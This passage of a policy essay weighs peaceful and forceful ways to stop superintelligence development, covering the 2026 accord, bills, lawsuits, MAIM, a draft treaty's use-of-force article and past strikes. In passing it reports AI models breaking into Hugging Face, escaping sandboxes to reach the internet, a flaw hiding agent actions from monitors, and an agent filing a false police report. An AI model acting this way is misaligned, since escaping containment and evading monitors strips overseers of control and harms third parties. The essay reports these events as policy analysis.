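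The act also requires the developers to have solved much of the problem that it is supposed to give them time to solve. Their system has to be powerful enough to overcome every competitor and reliable enough not to do anything worse. A weaker system would be easier to test and control, but less likely to succeed. If the developers overestimated how well they had aligned a stronger system, they would be giving a misaligned superintelligence permission to attack the world's infrastructure. Yudkowsky's own proposals since 2023 rely on governments instead.

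## Peaceful means and whether they have been exhausted

If people might be unable to stop a superintelligence once it is finished, any force would have to be used before then, while milder measures may still work. Force is unnecessary as long as one of those measures has a good enough chance of working, though governments don't have to wait for hopeless ones to fail. By December 2026 people had tried petitions, lobbying, voluntary pauses, a presidential accord, diplomacy and lawsuits, but hardly any of these legally obliged anyone to stop.

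### The campaign for a prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter on AI and the law, reports that it had about 68,000 signatures in late 2025. The signatories come from across American politics. Miotti mentions Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

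The conditions probably helped the Statement attract signatures, because someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence can sign alongside someone who never wants one. But the conditions leave the hardest decisions open, because the Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or which public has to consent. A vote in the United States would not show that people in India had accepted the risk. The Statement is not binding, and its main effect so far has been on politicians, some of whom now quote it in draft laws.

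Miotti's nonprofit, ControlAI, lobbies those politicians directly. As of August 2026, ControlAI claimed in *Superintelligent AI* that its campaign had the support of more than 125 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, roughly a tenth of both Houses of Parliament combined, and more than 30 in Canada. It also claimed to have briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries. Supporting the campaign does not commit a lawmaker to any vote. On 8 September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. It would ban development in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill has support from several parties, but British bills rarely become law without the government's backing.

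In the United States, Sanders and Casar formally introduced their ban in late September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would also halt the training of any system that uses at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary set a lower bar, covering systems that only match people. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

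Both versions went to committee and stayed there. Democrats then won back Congress in the November elections, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Public support for a ban is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. In an October column for The Atlantic, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, Sanders wrote that 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74 per cent distrust the heads of AI companies and 73 per cent fear that AI could threaten human survival. The summary does not include the pollster, the sample or the wording of the questions. None of the figures measures support for a ban, and a person can want safeguards on AI without wanting to ban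 any of it. If the figures are roughly right, they are better evidence that the public has not consented to superintelligence than that most people would outlaw it.

### Employees, companies and the White House

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves (The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*). The signatories included 550 people from Anthropic, 369 from OpenAI, 202 from Google and 73 from Meta, but none from SpaceX's AI division (El Patagónico, *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites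 a su desarrollo*).

Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, explains that the letter's signatories want governments to have the means to slow AI ready in case it begins to improve itself faster than people can control. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories also say that no company can slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop unilaterally.

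An agreement could solve a problem of this kind without violence. If each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its competitors do too, it needs reliable evidence that they are doing so. The letter is only modest evidence of what the companies would accept, because employees risk little by endorsing a slowdown that nobody has the means to order. Dario Amodei signed it. Sam Altman did not, though he said that the industry might have to pace itself in a way that did not look like collusion between the leading companies.

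OpenAI has stopped work on its own initiative. It paused some testing and delayed its largest training runs after the Hugging Face incident. In September, it suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the suspension OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the resumption three weeks later.

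The pause shows that a leading developer can halt its most valuable work at short notice and make it safer. But OpenAI alone decided how long to stop. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI paused for eleven days to repair its safeguards, and it still intends to build the system they are meant to contain.

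The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would let outsiders check such repairs. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page commitment to four layers of oversight: each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

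The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have their internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The accord could make an escape like September's less likely. But a company could meet every deadline and still build a superintelligence, because none of the four commitments limits how capable a model may be.

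### Talks between the United States and China

Even a binding American law would not stop a Chinese laboratory. The two governments began to discuss AI within their trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they had held a first exchange by 24 September. Within days, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to make the dialogue a separate institution and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which say almost the same thing, except that the American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promise to exchange views, but neither promises to slow development.

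The channel could still prevent a war. If escaped agents from one country shut down a hospital in the other, the government there might assume a rival had attacked it, and an early explanation could keep it from retaliating. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the countries allow.

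Events in November support both hope and doubt. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said both he and Xi want regulations. That same week, his administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The next round of the dialogue was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

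### The lawsuit against the developers

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to impose limits on AI companies that Congress had not imposed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. The plaintiffs want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

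The plaintiffs rely on existing California law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. They say the companies violate it by creating a public nuisance and by letting their models break into other people's computers. As evidence, they cite incidents such as an AI agent sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, along with the companies' own statements. These include Amodei's estimate of the risk and Anthropic's warning to investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with these dangers. They presumably say this to show that they have a right to sue.

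The order would require more of companies than any other measure tried so far. A company that ignored it would be in contempt of court, while ignoring the accord would bring embarrassment at worst. The order also wouldn't need to define superintelligence, since it compares each company's next model with its last. But a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, so a company might break such an order without doing any training.

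The suit will not restrain any developer unless a judge grants the order, which would cover only five. The plaintiffs in other cases have asked for less. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking the court, among other things, to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

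### What made earlier prohibitions possible

States have agreed to give up technologies before. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. The ban was narrow enough that armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, so they lost little by agreeing. Most people also find the deliberate blinding of soldiers repugnant, whatever they think of war.

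The ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent. The 1972 convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Chesterman counts biological weapons, chemical weapons and human cloning among existing red lines. But he warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive the work underground or abroad.

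The draft bill that ControlAI has shared with congressional offices copies the laser protocol's most useful feature, its narrow scope. It would prohibit only superintelligence and leave other AI for defence and industry alone. But an army can live without blinding lasers, while many governments expect superintelligence to bring wealth and military supremacy. They would have much less reason to cheat on a ban if they came to believe that a superintelligence would destroy whoever built it. A treaty therefore depends at least as much on persuading governments of the danger as on inspections, which would still be needed for governments that remained unpersuaded.

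### Whether anything milder is left

People who think persuasion is working can point out that it began only recently. Within a year of the Statement, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, world leaders had called at the United Nations for control of frontier AI, and China and the United States were talking. Governments have also shown that they can act quickly when they want to. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published in Persuasion that summer, describes how export controls on foreign users led Anthropic to disable two of its models altogether. The essay says that it is not too late for a treaty, but that time is running out.

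A pessimist would point out that those orders concerned releases, and that no government has yet stopped a company from training a more capable model. The companies' pauses have ended, the bills are still in committee, and the president who could sign an American ban opposes one. The employees' letter says the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which would leave less time for peaceful means to work. Supporters of a slowdown have been impatient with its progress. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation requires practical solutions. In *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Brakel (2026) wanted immediate limits on the use of AI to improve AI.

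Both readings may be right about the facts and differ over which process is faster. Suppose that a worldwide prohibition takes effect at a constant rate of *a* a year, and that somebody builds a lethal superintelligence at a constant rate of *b*. The chance that the prohibition comes first is then

a / (a + b)

With invented rates of 0.15 and 0.10, the chance that the ban arrives first is 60 per cent. It would fall to about 43 per cent if automated research doubled *b*, and rise to 75 per cent if pacing halved *b*. Miotti argues that slowing down alone would do nothing about the threat of extinction, which is true if nobody uses the extra time. But while a campaign for a ban is under way, a slowdown makes the ban more likely to arrive first.

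The same calculation is a problem for supporters of an early attack. A raid that halved *b* by destroying data centres, but also halved *a* by destroying the trust a treaty needs, would kill people and leave the odds unchanged. It would improve the odds only if it slowed development by a larger factor than it slowed diplomacy.

Whether peaceful means are exhausted also depends on which government is considering force. The US government could pass a law, and until it has tried, it can hardly claim that violence against companies on its own territory is its only choice. A foreign government cannot legislate for California, and it might argue that a law Washington refuses to pass is not an option for anyone else. That would be a fair complaint if the refusal were permanent, but the odds of legislation changed noticeably between September and November because Americans voted. A foreign government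 could also try sanctions, or offer to restrain its own companies in exchange, before concluding that only force was left.

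## Force by states: the proposals and their chances

A government that concluded that only force was left could draw on existing proposals. In TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium that states would enforce by airstrike if necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence. Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would entitle each member to take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to bombing. The proposals differ over who may attack, how much evidence an attack requires and whether anyone reviews it afterwards. All of them depend on force delaying a dangerous project, and attacks on nuclear programmes have a mixed record of causing delays.

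### The airstrike sentence in context

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. His own moratorium would be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wanted China to see that the United States was trying to prevent a danger to everyone, not seeking an advantage.

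Force comes at the end of this list. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

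Some readers accused him of calling for violence, and some thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied within two days, in notes that now accompany an online copy of the TIME article. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but without using nuclear weapons themselves. He said that the taboo against using them first still made sense to him.

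He also wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe a Russian cluster might kill everyone, while Russia believes they will back down if it threatens nuclear retaliation. If Russia is wrong, the allies bomb the cluster and a war begins that Russia could have avoided by taking them seriously. Yudkowsky points out that a clear warning would matter just as much if the cluster were harmless, because the allies would still act on what they believed.

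This reply answers the charge that he proposed using nuclear weapons. He was also charged with being willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war, and he says himself that he is. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely extinction is. At a 5 per cent risk of extinction, a strike with more than about a one in five chance of starting a war that killed 2 billion people would do more harm than good, even if it removed the whole danger.

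Even so, Yudkowsky makes only the limited claim. He argues that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to prison, and that lawful force really does differ from unlawful force. The difference is clear when police arrest somebody under their own country's law, but less clear when an alliance bombs a country that never accepted its rules. He concedes that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that such a strike would be "extraordinary". The article also leaves out much that a government would need to settle first, including who would check the intelligence and what would count as the end of the operation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

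### MAIM as a prediction and as a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a prediction about how states will behave. Rivals will sabotage any project that might give one country sole possession of a superintelligence, and because everyone can foresee this, the threat may be enough to stop anyone from trying. The paper presents this as the situation that states will find themselves in by default, and describes a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

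1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with the training so that the model turns out badly.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker disables a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. **Physical attacks.** The attacker destroys the data centre itself, though the paper calls such attacks "likely unnecessary".
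5. **Wider hostilities.** The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM resembles the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War in name more than in structure. In nuclear deterrence, a country that is attacked destroys the attacker in return, whereas under MAIM a country acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that the saboteur does not need to be identifiable, because a developer who expects sabotage from somebody has reason to hold back.

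Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* summarises the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to expand their ability to mount cyberattacks on AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja say threats of sabotage may be "proportionate and justifiable" when a rival is seeking complete power. This position is close to the limited claim in preferring milder measures and requiring proportion, but it is looser about authority, because each state that feels threatened decides for itself.

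The paper's recommendations are meant to make the stand-off safer. Rivals would discuss in advance which activities would provoke which responses, and let one another verify what their data centres were doing. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to kill many people and start a war. The threat of intervention could be enough by itself, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #49* from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

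### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The first difficulty is deciding what would set off an attack. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and MAIM does not. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

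Vagueness is safer when the forbidden act is far from anything people do every day, such as taking down a national power grid. But AI companies are automating more and more of their research, and an outsider would find it hard to tell when humans had stopped making the decisions. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that better inspection would let states agree on earlier red lines. This is a good answer if the inspections start before a crisis does.

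A separate objection is that a rival has little to lose by continuing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that deterrence works by attaching a penalty to an unwanted action, through a credible threat that the other side understands. It concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that a government loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it.

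A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain if its project succeeds, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *K* any extra loss the sabotage causes, beyond the loss of the project. If giving up is worth zero, the government gives up only when

s × K > (1 − s) × G

which is the same as

s > G / (G + K)

With invented values of 100 for *G* and 5 for *K*, the sabotage has to be more than 95 per cent certain to work to deter the government. If it also cost the government 50, say because the attack destroyed power stations it needed for other things, 67 per cent would be enough. So a threat limited to the AI project will deter hardly anyone who badly wants a superintelligence, and a large enough threat begins to look like war. The other way to change the result is to reduce *G* by persuading the government that a superintelligence would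 destroy whoever built it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. Sabotage would slow that government down, and protecting its data centres would use up money and time otherwise available for research. If it ignored milder attacks and demands for openness, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions. This last point is the weakest, because a company has many ordinary reasons to protect a building worth billions of dollars, including attacks like the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. If rivals treat such protection as evidence of aggression, a government can look hostile because it expects to be attacked.

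Rehman and his colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the attempt at world domination these threats would prevent is also unilateral and coercive, and argue that many complaints about MAIM are complaints about the race itself. This is partly right, since the mistrust would exist even if nobody had written the paper. But the argument defends MAIM only as a prediction. Justifying advice to prepare for sabotage requires comparing it with the alternatives, including the treaty that Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will eventually produce.

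### Article XII of the draft treaty

Article XII is the most detailed of the three plans and contains the most restrictions. Scher and colleagues say that agreements of this kind usually don't mention the use of force. They include it explicitly because they think the threat of force is central to making the treaty work, and because written conditions may make that threat harder to abuse.

| Subject | What Article XII provides |
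|---|---|
| Evidence | There must be credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the treaty, is carrying out or imminently intends work aimed at superintelligence in breach of its rules |
| Last resort | Force must be necessary and proportionate, and normally follows sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Permitted actions | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military attacks on AI hardware and the disabling of facilities |
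| Civilians | The attacker minimises harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
| Aims | Only preventing superintelligence; no annexation, permanent occupation, regime change or seizure of resources |
| Public statement | At the start, or as soon as security permits, the attacker explains its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop |
| Termination | The attack ends when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the owner verifiably gives up or loses the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over |
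| Other members | They do not retaliate or treat a measured action as a provocation |
| Review | The treaty's Executive Council examines every action for necessity, proportion and targeting |

Some of these conditions would be hard to evade. An attacker that had publicly promised to stop once a named data centre was out of action would embarrass itself if it then bombed a port. The permitted actions listed all target machines and buildings. They are only examples, so the list does not strictly rule out killing researchers, but a footnote elsewhere in the draft suggests that states might instead treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, in which case researchers would face trial.

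The treaty's loosest wording is in its last-resort requirement. States must try sanctions and diplomacy first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the state that wants to attack decides whether it faces one. Because the treaty is based on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive quickly and without much warning, a government could call almost any suspicious project time-sensitive. Some exception is hard to avoid, since a visa ban would be useless against a project a week from completion. The exception would be less dangerous if the attacker had to persuade at least one other government that the project was that close.

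Article XI of the draft lets a member with concerns about another demand an explanation. The other member must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines hoping that members would wait for a ruling before attacking. They accept that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

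The protection of civilians also has a gap. Suppose a data centre shares a power station with a hospital, and destroying the power station is the surest way to stop a training run. A commander could say the mission required it. The harm would also have to be proportionate, so the clause does not permit unlimited harm. But because the document treats humanity's survival as at stake, a commander could present almost any harm as proportionate.

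### A council that judges its own members

Article XII allows any member to attack without asking permission. The main check comes afterwards, when the Executive Council can respond to an unjustified attack by imposing extra monitoring, making the attacker give up chips, calling for sanctions or even recommending Protective Actions against it. At first the council has two members, the United States and China, and it makes such decisions only by consensus. The article that sets up the council doesn't require a member to recuse itself from its own case.

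If the United States bombed a site in a third country on poor evidence, the council could therefore condemn the attack only with American agreement. The same would be true for China. Smaller members would face a real review if both great powers disapproved, so the rule restrains the states least able to do damage.

The draft's veto makes it harder for a member to inspect a suspected site than to attack it. A member can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call. But the council must agree unanimously to make that call. If China suspected a data centre in Texas and asked for a challenge inspection, the United States could veto the request, but no veto would prevent China from attacking the data centre. Both countries would still have information from inspectors at declared sites and from their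 own intelligence agencies.

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that it reflects where power lies. They are probably right politically, since neither government would join a treaty that let the other and its allies outvote it. But this design would also make the review weakest in the cases most likely to lead to a world war.

States that never signed the treaty are in a worse position. Article XII lets members attack them, but only members can raise a complaint about the misuse of force. Only members promise not to retaliate, so a country outside the treaty would be free to call the attack an act of aggression and defend itself, and many other countries would probably agree with it. The authors answer that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so its builder cannot claim that the project is its own business. That explains why other countries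 would want to stop the project, but it does not give them the authority to judge it.

### Finding the right target

All of these plans require states to know what their rivals are building. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough. In his example of a false alarm, China buys a huge number of advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American officials mistake the purchase for a bid for superintelligence. They order sabotage, China retaliates, and the two countries begin to escalate.

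It is just as easy to imagine a state underestimating a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but neither would reveal a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less money and hardware than American developers were using. Arnold adds that progress may come faster than agencies can report it, and that the work may be spread over many laboratories.

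Spying can make matters worse. An agent who copies a rival's plans to judge its progress also gives his own government plans it might use to catch up. A country that expects spies may spread false information to appear further behind than it is, so each government has to consider that reassuring evidence may be fake.

In Arnold's most worrying scenario, each side has a reason to attack early, and knows that the other does too, even if neither is mistaken about the facts. Each reasons that the other will attack if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, and that waiting for this attack means losing. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the race and propose transparency as the remedy. Critics and defenders of MAIM want much the same thing on this point, but they disagree about whether rivals would open their laboratories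 to each other while also preparing to sabotage them.

The draft treaty would reduce the problem among its members, who would have to declare large clusters and admit inspectors. It also offers asylum to anyone who reports a hidden project, and to their family, and lets people report anonymously. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A secret project would need some of these people, and any of them might report it for fear that it would end the world. To find projects in countries outside the treaty, members would depend on spies, as they would under MAIM.

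### The record in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Governments have attacked dangerous technology before, and nuclear programmes are the closest comparison. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. In his notes to the TIME article, Yudkowsky cites the strike as a precedent and says that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

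Historians who have studied Iraq's programme are less sure. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded in her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, uranium enrichment. By the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Dan Reiter, a political scientist, had argued in 2005 that the raid did not deserve its reputation as a success.

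Yudkowsky's claim could still be true if Iraq would have sought a bomb anyway, since the reactor might then have been the quicker way to get one, but this can't be tested. Osirak is still poor evidence that bombing works, because the attack seems to have strengthened Iraq's determination while removing the part of its programme that outsiders could most easily watch. Iraq lost its weapons programme only after it had lost a war and had to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite those inspections as a precedent for Article XII, but the inspectors could work because Iraq had been defeated, and no coalition could expect to defeat China or the United States in the same way.

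Israel's attack on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 supports the view that force can stop a dangerous program without starting a war. Syria did not retaliate and apparently never rebuilt the reactor. It was a poor country with a single hidden plant and depended on foreign help, so it had few ways to start again.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, is the best-known case of covert sabotage. By outside estimates, it destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by making them spin until they broke. It killed nobody. Iran replaced the machines and continued to enrich uranium. The worm also escaped from the plant and infected computers in other countries. Losing control of a self-spreading weapon would be particularly bad if the target were an AI system that could study and copy it.

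In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites. Nine days later the United States also attacked, hitting sites that included Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. President Trump said the American strikes had obliterated their targets. An early assessment by American military intelligence reportedly found that they had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. American forces attacked Iran again in 2026. If this is the model for MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, MAIM looks more like a series of wars than a stable stand-off.

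### Rebuilding after a strike

AI projects may be easier to delay than nuclear ones in some respects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the leading data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies, so powerful states could interrupt it for months or years. A country that lost its chips and could not buy more would be in serious trouble.

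In other respects AI is a worse target than Iraq's reactor, which could not be copied. The finished product of a training run is a file, and a company can keep copies of it and the code in several countries. The people who wrote the code will still know how it works after a bombing.

Better algorithms make it easier to rebuild after a strike. At the rate mentioned earlier, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a strike destroyed a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, the same result would take about 11,000 chips two years later and about 1,200 after four years. The strike would gain the coalition some time, but American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which could easily have found the original site, might well miss its replacement.

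How much this matters depends on how the coalition uses the time a strike gains. The draft treaty's limits on algorithm research, if every country obeyed them, would slow the shrinking of the sites needed to build a superintelligence. A strike that led to such an agreement might be very valuable. If the strike instead convinced the target country that it would never be safe without its own superintelligence, the coalition would have to keep finding and bombing smaller and smaller sites.

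### Retaliation and escalation

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when these attacks took place. The leading AI projects are mostly in the United States and China, which both have them. A government whose data centre was attacked might still decide that it was not worth a nuclear war, and respond with a cyberattack or by bombing a data centre in return. But it might also doubt that the attack would stop there, because the first raid of a limited operation can look like the start of a general war to the country under attack.

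Public warnings of the kind Yudkowsky recommends would reduce this confusion, but they could also make it harder for anyone to back down. If the allies have vowed to destroy a cluster and its owner has vowed to retaliate with nuclear weapons, either leader could lose credibility by giving way. The warning prevents a war only if one side believes the other's threat and is willing to back down publicly.

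MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to keep conflicts at a lower level, and quiet sabotage is probably less likely than an air raid to start a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race and think it especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of sabotaging the leading programmes or stealing their models.

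For MAIM to remain stable, the leading countries have to leave their data centres exposed to attack, because a frightened rival that cannot quietly sabotage a project may bomb it instead. But the same weakness would help thieves, terrorists and an AI system trying to escape. A government would also have to persuade voters that leaving its most important industry undefended made them safer.

### Pretexts

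A state might also attack a rival's project for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Advanced chips and data centres are among a modern economy's most valuable assets, and a country that destroyed its competitor's would gain a commercial and military lead even if the project had not been dangerous. Article XII forbids using protection as an excuse for conquest or wider military aims. Its list of forbidden motives does not mention commercial advantage, but the general rule that force may be used only to prevent superintelligence would exclude it. Such a motive would be hard to prove, because an attacker who only wanted to prevent superintelligence would choose the same targets.

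The treaty's presumption about oversized training runs makes an accusation even easier. The attacker would only need to claim that its rival had exceeded a limit, and the bombing might destroy the records that could disprove the claim.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is also a warning. The United States and Britain invaded after telling the Security Council, publicly and in detail, that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. United Nations inspectors in Iraq at the time had found no such weapons and wanted to keep looking, and it turned out that there were none. Historians still argue about how far the leaders believed their own case, but a public statement of the kind Article XII requires would not have prevented the war, since they had already made one.

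A stronger version of Article XII could require the attacker to request an inspection first, and allow force only if the target refused or the inspectors found a violation. No council member could veto the request. A government that was complying could then save its data centre by letting inspectors in. The draft's deadline for access suggests that this requirement could delay an attack by as little as a day.

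## Violence by private persons

A state that attacks under MIRI's draft treaty faces at least a weak review afterwards, but a person who attacks an AI company on his own answers to nobody until he is in court. Such private attacks have been rare, and the best-known groups that warn about extinction condemn them. Some critics reply that people who believe those warnings cannot consistently object to the attacks.

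### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate alight. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside, and that police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the Justice Department alleges that he had travelled to California to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives. It notes that these are allegations and that he is presumed innocent.

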